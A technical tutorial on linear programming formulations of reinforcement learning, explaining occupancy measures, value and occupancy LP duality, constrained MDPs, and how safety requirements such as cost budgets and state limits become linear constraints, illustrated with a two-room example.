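# Dual linear programming in reinforcement learning and safety constraints on occupancy

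## What are a policy, a return and an occupancy measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Engineers usually treat this as a search for a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The same problem can also be written as a search for the best way for the agent to divide its time among situations and actions. This second form is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem with a well-developed theory, and in it many safety requirements become direct limits on how the agent divides its time.

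### Decision processes and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) defines a finite MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

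The numerical examples use an MDP with two rooms, C and L. The agent starts in C and at each step chooses which room to be in next. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in L and 0 for each step in C. The discount factor γ is 0.9. We can think of L as lucrative but dangerous.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state, and stochastic otherwise. The return of a run is its discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of an immediate one. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. Averaging V^π over the starting distribution gives the policy's expected return, J(π), which the agent tries to maximize.

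Suppose the agent always chooses L. It spends step 0 in C and every later step in L, so its return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. If it had started in L, its return would have been 10, the highest any policy can achieve here. So V(C) = 9 and V(L) = 10 under this policy.

### Occupancy: where the discounted time goes

The occupancy measure of a policy records the discounted share of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action:

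d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), with t running from 0 to infinity.

The probability on the right is the chance that the agent is in s and takes a at step t. The factor γᵗ discounts that step just as it discounts rewards, and the factor 1−γ makes the entries of d sum to 1. Summing d(s,a) over the actions gives the state occupancy d(s).

In the two-room example, step 0 carries a weight of 0.1, step 1 a weight of 0.09, and so on. An agent that always chooses L therefore has d(C) = 0.1 and d(L) = 0.9. Other policies divide the time differently:

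| Policy | d(C) | d(L) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose L | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Switch rooms at every step | 0.526 | 0.474 | 4.74 |
| Choose L with probability 1/3 at every step | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3 |

These are shares of discounted time, not of clock time. An agent that always chooses L spends all but the first step of an endless run there, yet its occupancy of L is only 0.9, because the first step carries a tenth of the total weight. With γ = 0.99, its occupancy would be 0.99. *Lecture 3* (Cevher, 2025), from a reinforcement learning course at the Swiss university EPFL, illustrates the same effect on a grid, where the starting distribution matters less as γ rises. This effect matters when setting a limit on occupancy, since at γ = 0.9 the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight.

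The name and scaling of the occupancy measure vary between papers. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a "visitation distribution" over runs of finite length. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a "state density" that omits the factor 1−γ, so it equals d(s)/(1−γ) and sums to 10 in the two-room example. This density is the expected discounted number of visits to a state, whereas d(s) is the state's share of those visits. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) extends the definition to agents that remember earlier steps, provided they erase their memory at the start of each run.

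### The return is linear in occupancy but not in the policy

The main attraction of the occupancy measure is how simple the expected return becomes. Cevher's derivation takes three steps. First write the reward at step t as a sum over all state-action pairs, in which only the pair that actually occurs contributes. Then take expectations, which turns "this pair occurred" into the probability P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a). Finally exchange the order of the two sums, a legitimate move because the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. The sum over time is now exactly the one in the definition of d, and so

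(1−γ) J(π) = Σ r(s,a) d(s,a), summed over all states and actions.

The formula multiplies each entry of d by a fixed number, the reward, so an occupancy measure halfway between two others has a return halfway between theirs. In the two-room example, the formula reduces to (1−γ)J = d(L), which is why the last column of the table is ten times the one before it.

Nothing so tidy holds for the policy. Let p be the probability of choosing L from room C, and q the probability of choosing L from room L. A step in L always follows a choice of L one step earlier, and the delay costs a factor of 0.9, so d(L) = 0.9 [p d(C) + q d(L)]. Since d(C) = 1 − d(L), this gives

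d(L) = 0.9p / (1 + 0.9p − 0.9q).

The policy's probabilities appear in the denominator as well as the numerator, so occupancy is not linear in them. The policy that always chooses L (p = 1, q = 1) has an occupancy of L of 0.9, and the one that switches rooms at every step (p = 1, q = 0) has 0.474. The average of the two is 0.687, but the policy halfway between them (p = 1, q = ½) has an occupancy of only 0.621. An agent that tossed a coin once, at the start, and then stuck to one of the two policies would reach 0.687 on average, while a memoryless policy with p = 1 needs q ≈ 0.655 to match it. The curve bends the opposite way along some other lines. With q = 1, for example, moving p from 0 to ½ raises d(L) from 0 to 0.818, much more than half of the distance to 0.9.

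Agarwal and colleagues prove the general point with a small MDP whose value is not concave in the policy, so the standard guarantees of convex optimisation do not apply. They also prove that simple gradient ascent on the action probabilities still reaches the best policy in a finite MDP, given exact gradients and a starting distribution that covers the states an optimal policy visits. The linear form is therefore more a convenience than a necessity for plain reward maximisation. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) nonetheless takes the occupancy measure, rather than the policy, as the primary solution of an MDP. Dividing d(s,a) by d(s) recovers the policy, since it gives the probability of action a in state s. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the standard recipe as finding the best occupancy first and then conditioning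 on the state.

### Linear programs, duals and prices

A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear equations or inequalities. Consider a bakery with 10 hours of oven time. An hour of bread earns 3 and an hour of cakes earns 5, but the pastry cook is there for only 4 hours. With x hours of bread and y hours of cakes, neither of them negative, the bakery's problem fits on two lines:

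maximise 3x + 5y
subject to x + y ≤ 10 and y ≤ 4.

The answer is 6 hours of bread and 4 of cakes, for a profit of 38.

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with one variable for each constraint of the original. Here the dual variables are an hourly price u for the oven and an hourly price v for the cook. Suppose an outsider wants to hire both for the day as cheaply as possible. The bakery will agree only if hiring them out earns at least as much as baking, both for bread (u ≥ 3) and for cakes (u + v ≥ 5). So the outsider minimises 10u + 4v subject to those two conditions, with neither price negative. The solution is u = 3 and v = 2, at a total cost of 38.

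At any prices the bakery would accept, its resources cost at least as much as any feasible baking plan earns. This is weak duality. The two totals agree because of a less obvious result, strong duality, by which the best plan earns exactly what the resources cost at the cheapest acceptable prices. *Duality*, a chapter of lecture notes by Van Roy and Mason, proves both results and explains the dual variables as "shadow prices", the most that the owner should pay for one more unit of a resource. The cook's shadow price is 2 because an extra hour of the cook's time turns an hour of bread into an hour of cakes, which gains 5 − 3. In the chapter's example of a car and truck factory, one extra percentage point of metal-stamping capacity is worth about $0.68 million and one of engine assembly about $0.09 million. Extra car or truck assembly capacity is worth nothing because the factory is not using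 all it has, and a constraint with slack always has a price of zero.

These prices are also known as Lagrange multipliers. Instead of imposing the 4-hour limit, we can charge the bakery v for every hour of cakes. At v = 1 the bakery would bake only cakes, and at v = 3 only bread. At exactly v = 2, every plan that fills the oven is equally good, so the plan with 4 hours of cakes is among the best but is not the only one. In reinforcement learning too, the right price can make a plan that meets the limit optimal without making it the only optimal plan.

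The dual of a dual is the original program, so either program in a pair can be called the "primal", and authors in reinforcement learning disagree about which one should be. Naming each program by its unknowns is safer. The value LP is over state values, and the occupancy LP is over d.

### Constrained decision processes

A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds to an ordinary MDP one or more cost functions c₁, c₂, …, each with a budget b₁, b₂, …. The agent must maximise its expected return while keeping J_c(π) ≤ b for each cost c and its budget b. Here J_c is the same expected discounted sum as J, with the cost in place of the reward. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book. Its publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay and high throughput, who minimises one cost subject to limits on the others.

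In the two-room example, let a step in L cost 1 and a step in C cost 0. The expected discounted cost is then d(L)/(1−γ), or ten times d(L), so a budget of 3 means d(L) ≤ 0.3. The last policy in the table meets this limit exactly, and it is stochastic. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but a CMDP may not, as Roy and colleagues note. Here the memoryless deterministic policies have d(L) values of 0, 0.474 and 0.9, so the only ones within the limit never enter L and collect no reward.

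Safety researchers care about this formulation because a designer often knows how much time in a dangerous region is tolerable, but not what penalty would produce it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, points out that there is no way to check before training which penalty corresponds to a given safety specification. The two rooms are an extreme case. With a penalty of w for each step in L, the agent maximises (1−w)·d(L),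 so it spends as much time in L as it can if w is below 1 and none if w is above 1. At w = 1 it is indifferent, so no fixed penalty singles out 0.3.

Roy and colleagues measured how hard it can be to find suitable penalty weights, using a navigation task built for video-game characters. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With the marker requirement alone, all seven training runs satisfied it and many also did well at the task. With the lava requirement added, 2 of 49 runs produced a compliant policy that did well at the task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs did. A finer grid or an experienced engineer might well have found suitable weights,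 so this is evidence that the search is hard, not proof that no such weights exist.

The difficulty also arises outside reinforcement learning. In *Position*, a paper on constraints in deep learning generally, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) describe a network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero, and finding a suitable penalty by bisection took seven full training runs. They also argue that stated limits help accountability, because outsiders can check them and relaxing one visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They accept penalties for preferences that are negotiable.

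None of this helps if the designer has marked the wrong region as dangerous. Ray and colleagues respond to the complaint that constrained reinforcement learning merely moves the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the costs. They argue that developers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that a rule against striking a person would carry over from one job to the next better than a reward for assembling widgets.

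## Why can reinforcement learning be written as a linear program over occupancy measures?

Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, but a linear program also needs linear conditions that hold for exactly those distributions some policy can produce. In the two-room example, no policy achieves d(L) = 1, because every run begins in C. The conditions follow from the Bellman equation, the standard description of optimal values.

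### From the Bellman equation to the value LP

Let V*(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. The Bellman equation relates these values to one another:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ], with the sum over next states s′.

The best return from state s, V*(s), equals the largest total over actions of the immediate reward plus the discounted best return from the next state. This equation has only one solution. If two guesses at V* differ by at most d, substituting each into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γd. A solution is unchanged by this substitution, so any two solutions must be equal because γ < 1.

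The maximum makes the equation nonlinear. Cevher removes it by asking for less. A maximum is at least as large as each of the terms it ranges over, so V* satisfies

V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), for every state s and action a,

and each of these inequalities is linear in V. Many other functions satisfy them too. In the two-room example V = 100 in both rooms does, since 100 ≥ 1 + 0.9 × 100. But no such function lies below V* in any state. Write TV for the result of putting V into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so that the inequalities amount to V ≥ TV. A larger input to T never gives a smaller output, so applying T to both sides gives TV ≥ T²V, then T²V ≥ T³V, and so on. The sequence converges to V*, and V is therefore at least V*.

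Since V* is the smallest function that satisfies the inequalities, we can find it by minimising. With μ(s) for the probability of starting in s, the value LP is

minimise (1−γ) Σ μ(s) V(s)
subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every s and a.

If every μ(s) is positive, V* is the only solution. A state with μ(s) = 0 does not appear in the objective, so a solution may set its value too high. If the two-room example paid its reward in C instead of L, the agent would stay in C, with V(C) = 10. Any V(L) between 9 and 10 would then solve the program, although the true value is 9.

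### Taking the dual

In the bakery example a Lagrange multiplier was a charge for breaking a limit. Here each inequality gets a multiplier d(s,a) ≥ 0, which for the moment is only a price. Adding the charges to the objective gives

(1−γ) Σ μ(s) V(s) + Σ d(s,a) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s) ].

The bracket is positive exactly when V breaks the inequality for s and a, so a violation raises a total that we are trying to make small. Collecting the terms that contain each V(s) turns the same expression into

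Σ r(s,a) d(s,a) + Σ V(s) [ (1−γ)μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′) − Σₐ d(s,a) ].

V(s) can be any number, positive or negative. If the bracket for some state is not zero, a suitable choice of V(s) pushes the total down without limit, and such prices tell us nothing about the minimum. The useful prices make every bracket zero, at which point V drops out. The dual looks for the prices that make the remaining term as large as possible:

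maximise Σ r(s,a) d(s,a)
subject to Σₐ d(s,a) = (1−γ)μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′) for every s, and d(s,a) ≥ 0.

This is the occupancy LP, and its equations are the flow constraints. Each one requires the time spent in a state s to equal the time due to starting in s plus the discounted time due to transitions into s. Summing the equations over all states gives Σd = (1−γ) + γΣd, so the entries of d add up to 1 without a separate constraint.

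In the two-room example an action is a choice of next room, and d(C→L) can stand for the share of time spent in C choosing L. The occupancy LP is

maximise d(L→C) + d(L→L)
subject to d(C→C) + d(C→L) = 0.1 + 0.9 [d(C→C) + d(L→C)]
and d(L→C) + d(L→L) = 0.9 [d(C→L) + d(L→L)],

with no entry negative. The value LP is to minimise 0.1·V(C) subject to the four inequalities in this table.

| Choice | Inequality | Slack at V(C) = 9, V(L) = 10 | Optimal d |
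|---|---|---|---|
| C→C | V(C) ≥ 0.9 V(C) | 0.9 | 0 |
| C→L | V(C) ≥ 0.9 V(L) | 0 | 0.1 |
| L→C | V(L) ≥ 1 + 0.9 V(C) | 0.9 | 0 |
| L→L | V(L) ≥ 1 + 0.9 V(L) | 0 | 0.9 |

The last inequality requires V(L) ≥ 10, and the second then requires V(C) ≥ 9, so the minimum of 0.1·V(C) is 0.9. The occupancies in the last column satisfy both flow constraints and give d(L) = 0.9. The two totals agree, as strong duality requires, so both solutions are optimal.

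For any V that satisfies the inequalities and any d that satisfies the flow constraints, the value total exceeds the occupancy total by the sum of d(s,a) times the slack over all s and a. With the optimal V, the slack column therefore gives the loss per unit of time spent on each wrong choice. The policy that switches rooms at every step spends 0.474 of its time in L choosing C, so it loses 0.474 × 0.9 ≈ 0.426, and its occupancy total is 0.474 instead of 0.9. The state values are also shadow prices, one for each flow constraint. Moving a small amount of starting probability from C to L raises the expected return by V(L) − V(C) = 1 per unit moved.

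### Every feasible point is the occupancy measure of a policy

So far, d is a set of dual variables that satisfy a balance equation. To call d an occupancy measure, we need to show that every policy's occupancy measure is feasible and that every feasible d is the occupancy measure of some policy.

First, the occupancy measure d of any policy satisfies the flow constraints. The agent starts in s with probability μ(s), which contributes (1−γ)μ(s) to its occupancy of s. To be in s at a later step, it must have taken some action a′ in some state s′ one step earlier that led to s. Each later visit is discounted by one more factor of γ than the step before it, so together these visits contribute γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′). Adding the two contributions gives the flow constraint for s. This argument doesn't require the agent to choose its action based on the current state alone, so the occupancy measure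 of an agent with a memory satisfies the same equations. Students prove this stronger statement in the University of Washington's *Homework 3* for a course on reinforcement learning.

Now take any d that satisfies the flow constraints, and recover a policy from it by the usual division, π(a|s) = d(s,a)/d(s).

If the agent follows this π, is d really its occupancy measure? Substituting d(s′,a′) = d(s′)π(a′|s′) into the flow constraints leaves one linear equation per state:

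d(s) = (1−γ)μ(s) + γ Σ P_π(s|s′) d(s′),

where P_π(s|s′) is the probability that an agent following π moves from s′ to s. The true state occupancy of π satisfies these equations too, by the argument of the last paragraph. It remains to show that they have only one solution. If there were two, their difference e would satisfy e(s) = γ Σ P_π(s|s′) e(s′). Moving numbers around with probabilities cannot increase the sum of their absolute values, so Σ|e| would be at most γΣ|e|, and since γ is below 1, e must be zero. Hence d(s) is the state occupancy of π, and multiplying by π(a|s) gives back d(s,a).

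*Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (Junyu Zhang, Bedi and colleagues, 2020) solves the equations by inverting the matrix I − γP. The inverse expands into the series I + γP + γ²P² + …, with one term for each step of the run. The paper's convergence proof bounds the Euclidean norm of γP by γ. That bound fails for the policy that always chooses L, where the norm is 0.9 × √2 ≈ 1.27, but the absolute-value argument above repairs the proof.

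Memory therefore does not enlarge the set of possible occupancies. For the earlier agent that tosses a coin at the start, the formula for π gives a memoryless policy with the same occupancy, which stays in L with probability d(L→L)/d(L) = 0.45/0.687 ≈ 0.655.

The formula is undefined at a state with d(s) = 0, because it divides zero by zero. The policy can choose any action there without changing the occupancy measure, since the agent never reaches that state. *Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) calls the policy with a given occupancy measure unique, which is true only up to such choices. In the two-room example, an agent that always stays in C has the same occupancy measure whatever its policy is in L. This is harmless while the model is right, but if a fault puts a real agent in a state that it should never visit under the model, the solution of the occupancy LP does not specify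 what to do next.

A starting distribution μ that gives every state some weight avoids the problem, since d(s) is at least (1−γ)μ(s). This has no downside for plain reward maximisation, because the same policy is optimal for every positive μ. With limits on occupancy, changing μ changes the optimisation problem, because the time that counts against a limit depends on where runs begin.

### Why the corners are deterministic policies

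The flow constraints and the requirement that no entry is negative define a polytope, a flat-sided shape in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. In the two-room example, which has four unknowns and two equations, the polytope is a triangle. Its corners are the occupancy measures of three kinds of agent: one that stays in C, one that switches at every step and one that always chooses L. The four deterministic memoryless policies give only three corners because two of them never leave C and differ only in what they would do in L.

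The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* cover the general case with a counting argument from Martin Puterman's textbook. At a corner of a linear program with k equations, at most k unknowns are positive. The occupancy LP has |S| equations, where |S| is the number of states, so at most |S| occupancies are positive at a corner. If the agent visits every state, each state needs at least one action with positive occupancy. Each state therefore has exactly one such action, and the policy is deterministic.

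If a policy randomises in only one state, its occupancy measure lies on the straight line between two corners. For example, suppose an agent always moves from C to L and stays in L with probability q. As q goes from 0 to 1, its occupancy measure moves along the side of the triangle from "switch" to "always L". It does not move at a constant rate as q increases, so the policy with q = 1/2 does not have the occupancy measure at the midpoint of that side.

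A linear objective reaches its maximum at some corner of the polytope, so an ordinary finite MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. When two corners tie, every point on the line between them is also optimal, and a solver may return a randomised policy. Adding an occupancy limit can cut through the polytope and create new corners where the policy must be randomised.

A policy is easier to recover from an optimal d than from V*. With d, we divide d(s,a) by Σ_a′ d(s,a′) to get the probability of taking action a in state s. With V*, we need the rewards and transition probabilities again to find the action in each state that maximizes r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′).

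### Origins, and a clash of names

Both programs date from around 1960. Cevher credits Alan Manne (1960) with the value LP, while Sikchi and colleagues cite the same paper for the program over visits. The two programs are duals, so this difference in attribution matters little. François d'Epenoux worked out the discounted case at about the same time, for a production and storage problem. Sikchi and colleagues also cite de Ghellinck and Eppen (1967) and Denardo (1970).

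In 1988, Vivek Borkar used convex analysis to study the set of occupancy measures directly, and he extended this approach to continuous states and actions, where the linear programs have infinitely many unknowns. Onésimo Hernández-Lerma and Jean Lasserre developed the theory of these programs further in the 1990s.

Other work tried to make the value LP smaller. In the 1980s Schweitzer and Seidmann proposed writing V as a weighted sum of a few chosen features, which leaves only the weights as unknowns, and relaxing the inequalities. Daniela de Farias and Benjamin Van Roy analysed this approach in 2003 and 2004. Fewer unknowns in the value LP mean fewer constraints in its dual, so the flow constraints hold only in certain weighted combinations, not in each state separately. A solution to the dual may then not be the occupancy measure of any policy, and a safety limit placed on it may not limit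 the time an actual agent spends in any state.

As for which program is the "primal", usage depends on where an author starts.

| Work | Value LP | Occupancy LP | Symbol for occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cevher | primal | dual | λ, summing to 1 |
| Junyu Zhang and colleagues | primal | dual | λ, summing to 1/(1−γ) |
| Sikchi and colleagues | dual | primal | d, summing to 1 |

Sikchi and colleagues add a penalty to the objective for straying from logged data, so their programs are convex but no longer linear. The pairing of values with occupancies is the same. Papers differ in what they call "dual". Junyu Zhang and colleagues write of risk "in the dual domain" to mean a function of occupancy, while Sikchi and colleagues use "Dual RL" to mean solving for values. Nachum and Dai (2020) call the labels "primal" and "dual" arbitrary and use them interchangeably in *Reinforcement Learning via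 Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*, a review that covers much of this material.

### How large are the programs, and can we solve them?

With |S| states and |A| actions, the value LP has |S| unknowns and |S||A| inequalities. The occupancy LP has |S||A| nonnegative unknowns and |S| equations. For a robot on a 100-by-100 grid with four moves, the occupancy LP has 40,000 unknowns, which ordinary solvers can easily handle. But the number of states tends to grow exponentially with the number of facts needed to describe a state, and fifty yes-or-no facts give about 10¹⁵ states.

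The usual alternative is dynamic programming. Its simplest form, value iteration, starts with a guess at V and applies T repeatedly until the result stops changing. Each sweep multiplies the error by γ, so reducing the error a thousandfold takes 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 688 at γ = 0.99. Cevher therefore recommends dynamic programming for short horizons and linear programming for long ones, since the running time of linear programming need not grow with 1/(1−γ).

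On 24 November 2026, OpenAI settled one of the two big open problems in linear programming with a strongly polynomial algorithm, one of several results that Kalai (2026) describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method had already shown that linear programs are solvable in weakly polynomial time. The bound on the number of arithmetic operations then grows with the number of digits in the data as well as with the number of unknowns and constraints, as the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. For a strongly polynomial algorithm, the bound does not depend on the number of digits.

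For an MDP with known transition probabilities, either program can now be solved in a number of operations bounded by a polynomial in |S| and |A| alone, regardless of how many digits the rewards, the probabilities and γ contain. Yinyu Ye had already proved part of this in 2011, showing that the simplex method and policy iteration, another form of dynamic programming, are strongly polynomial for discounted MDPs. However, Ye's bound grows as γ approaches 1 and does not apply to MDPs with added constraints. The new algorithm covers constrained MDPs because they are still linear programs.

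A polynomial-time algorithm is still impractical when |S| is 10¹⁵. A solver also needs the transition probabilities, and in reinforcement learning, as Nachum and Dai stress, the learner knows its environment only through sampled experience. Samples can still estimate the expression with multipliers from which we derived the occupancy LP, because the transition probabilities enter it only as an average over next states. Learning algorithms therefore tend to work on that expression instead of calling a solver. In deep reinforcement learning, the unknowns are the weights of a neural network, and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* describes the map from those weights to the occupancy measure as highly non-convex. A learning algorithm therefore cannot move freely within the polytope, even though the polytope itself is just as simple as before.

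The second open problem concerned the simplex method, which moves between corners of a polytope along its edges. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a reasonably short route always joins any two corners. In February 2026 *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) still described it as the central open problem in its area, and in November OpenAI disproved it. Short routes still exist in ordinary MDPs. Changing a deterministic policy's action in one state moves its occupancy measure along a single edge, or not at all if the agent never visits that state, so a route of at most |S| edges joins any two corners. Added constraints can change the polytope so that this argument no longer holds. Even then, Huiberts sees little practical relevance, since the smallest counterexample has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions and real simplex codes do not keep strictly to the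 corners.

### Long-run averages

Discounting is a poor fit for some safety requirements, since an operator may care what share of its time a machine spends in a dangerous state over years of use. The natural measure is then the long-run average, q(s,a), the limit of the expected fraction of steps on which the agent is in s and takes a. The starting term disappears from the flow constraints, which become

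Σₐ q(s,a) = Σ P(s|s′,a′) q(s′,a′) for every s,

and since these no longer imply that the entries sum to 1, we have to add that as a constraint.

Without discounting, some solutions do not correspond to a policy. In the two-room example, suppose q(C→C) = 0.7 and q(L→L) = 0.3, with no moves between rooms. This satisfies the constraints, but the policy recovered from it is to stay in the current room, so an agent that starts in C spends all its time there. With discounting, the starting term rules out such solutions, because any time spent in L then requires a move from C.

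How badly the match between policies and feasible points fails depends on the MDP. Altman's book shows that they still match if the MDP is unichain, meaning that every policy eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting, wherever it starts. The two-room example is not unichain, because the policy "stay where you are" has two such groups. It is weakly communicating, a looser condition under which some policy can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good.

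For that case, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) prove in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* that memoryless policies can achieve every corner and every interior point of the polytope, so only boundary points other than the corners can be missing. In the two-room example, the polytope is again a triangle, with corners for "all time in C", "all time in L" and "switch at every step". An agent that starts in C can achieve all three corners, but no point strictly between the first two. The set of achievable occupancies is therefore not convex, and optimising over it is not a linear program.

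Strong duality still holds. Because the interior is achievable, policies can get arbitrarily close to the best value in the full polytope. The corners are also achievable, and for any fixed multiplier on the constraint some corner is optimal, so the missing points do not change the optimal value of the problem with that multiplier. Linear programming duality for the full polytope therefore carries over, and the right multiplier again gives the best constrained value. The theorem concerns values, though, and there may be no policy that attains them. Suppose L gives a reward of 1 per step, each move between rooms carries a small penalty, and the agent may spend at most 0.3 of its time in L. A memoryless agent does better the more rarely it moves, and its value approaches 0.3 without reaching it.

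Yu and colleagues use the result to build a learning algorithm for MDPs whose rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in known features. Over T steps, the algorithm's total constraint violation and the reward it loses relative to the best permitted policy both grow no faster than about T^(2/3), improving on the best earlier bound of T^(3/4). They leave open whether strong duality holds for the most general MDPs, where there may be no policy that connects the states.

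The theorem also covers only a single constraint, and it can fail when there are two, as the two-room example shows. Suppose the time in L is limited to 0.3 and the long-run share of moves must be zero. The linear program still has a solution with value 0.3, which spends 0.7 of the time in C and 0.3 in L with no moves. But any memoryless policy that starts in C and meets both limits must stay there and earns no reward. No choice of Lagrange multipliers closes this gap, though allowing any positive share of moves does.

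## Which safety requirements can be written as constraints on occupancy?

Many everyday safety requirements are linear or convex in d. Adding a linear constraint on d to the occupancy LP gives another linear program. A constraint is convex if every mixture of two occupancy measures that satisfy it also satisfies it. Convex constraints are nearly as convenient as linear ones, because a solution is optimal if no small allowed change to it increases expected reward.

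### Cost budgets

The budget of a CMDP is the most familiar case. The derivation that made the return linear in occupancy works for a cost as well as for a reward, so J_c(π) ≤ b becomes

Σ c(s,a) d(s,a) ≤ (1−γ) b, summed over all states and actions.

The cost can be anything a designer can assign to a state and an action. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) mentions collisions for self-driving cars, actuation budgets for robots and operating temperatures in industrial control. Adding budgets on such costs turns the occupancy LP into the standard linear program for CMDPs. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) writes this program with the same normalization, in which occupancies sum to 1, and bases its learning results on it.

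A budget limits a total, so an agent can make up for a dangerous step now with careful steps later. Other requirements apply to particular steps. Li and colleagues handle both kinds by fixing the length of each run and giving each step h its own distribution d_h(s,a). "The chance of a collision at step 5 is at most 0.001" is then a linear constraint on d₅. However, the program needs a separate set of unknowns for every step.

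### Limits on states, regions and actions

We can also bound the occupancy of individual states:

κ_min(s) ≤ d(s) ≤ κ_max(s).

Qin and colleagues give the example of electric vehicles in Manhattan that must never run low on charge, where each charging station holds a limited number of vehicles. Each station's capacity becomes an upper limit on its occupancy. Lower limits suit required tasks rather than hazards. For example, a patrol robot might have to spend at least 2% of its time in each corridor.

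Suppose one new vehicle enters the city at each step, and each vehicle already there leaves with probability 1−γ. In the long run, the expected number of vehicles in state s is d(s)/(1−γ), so a cap on the occupancy d(s) limits the average number of vehicles at a station, not the number at the busiest moment. Chen and Ames (2019), in *Duality between density function and value function*, treat density similarly, using a "supply function" to describe where new states enter the system. They apply density limits to robot navigation and traffic capacity when the dynamics are known, and Qin and colleagues extend the approach to learning without a model. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, use linear programming to find a convex set of policies that satisfy state constraints over runs of fixed length. Their method then projects the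 unconstrained optimal policy onto that set and guarantees a minimum reward.

Often the designer cares about a whole region. A minimum share of time in a safe set is the constraint

Σ d(s) ≥ 1−ε, summed over the safe states,

or equivalently a cap of ε on the total occupancy of the unsafe states. "Stay off the lava 99% of the time" has this form, with ε = 0.01. It is a single constraint, however many states the region contains.

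Requirements about proportions are linear too, once we multiply both sides by the denominator. "When in state s, take action a with probability at most p" becomes d(s,a) ≤ p·d(s). "Of the time spent near schools, spend at most 5% above the speed limit" similarly becomes a linear inequality between two sums of occupancies.

### Do state limits express more than budgets?

Qin and colleagues argue that limits on every state are more expressive than cost budgets. They accept that a cap on a single state can be written as an ordinary cost budget, with a cost of 1 for visiting that state and 0 otherwise. But they object that limiting every state this way takes one value function per state, which means very many in a large MDP and infinitely many in a continuous state space.

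In a finite MDP, any advantage of state-by-state density constraints over budgets is in computation, not in what they can express. The cap d(s) ≤ κ is the same requirement as a budget of κ/(1−γ) on visits to s, and a floor is a budget with the signs reversed. If anything, budgets express more, because one budget can limit several states together. Suppose an MDP has two dangerous rooms and the agent may spend at most 0.3 of its time in the two combined. A single budget can state this limit. Separate caps of 0.3 could allow a total of 0.6, while separate caps of 0.15 would forbid the agent from spending 0.3 in one room and nothing in the other. Qin and colleagues call budgets a special case of density constraints, but to argue this they constrain a weighted sum of densities, and their problem statement includes only state-by-state bounds.

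The practical gains are more convincing. A designer who knows the capacity of each charging station can enter it directly, without tuning a cost function. An algorithm can estimate the occupancy of every state at once by counting visits, then combine all the multipliers into one adjusted reward. On a 100-by-100 grid with a cap on every square, it trains one value function instead of 10,000. But an algorithm for cost budgets could do the same, since each of these costs only counts visits. In a continuous state space, no finite list of budgets can limit the density at every point, but with finitely many samples an algorithm can only estimate density over small neighbourhoods anyway.

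### Limits relative to a trusted policy

To use any of these limits, the designer has to know which states are dangerous. Suppose that we don't know, but have a policy we trust, such as the usual behaviour of experienced human operators. Let d₀ be its occupancy measure. We can require that

d(s,a) ≤ C·d₀(s,a) for every s and a,

where C is a number of at least 1. For any cost c(s,a) that is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(s,a) and summing gives

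Σ c(s,a) d(s,a) ≤ C · Σ c(s,a) d₀(s,a).

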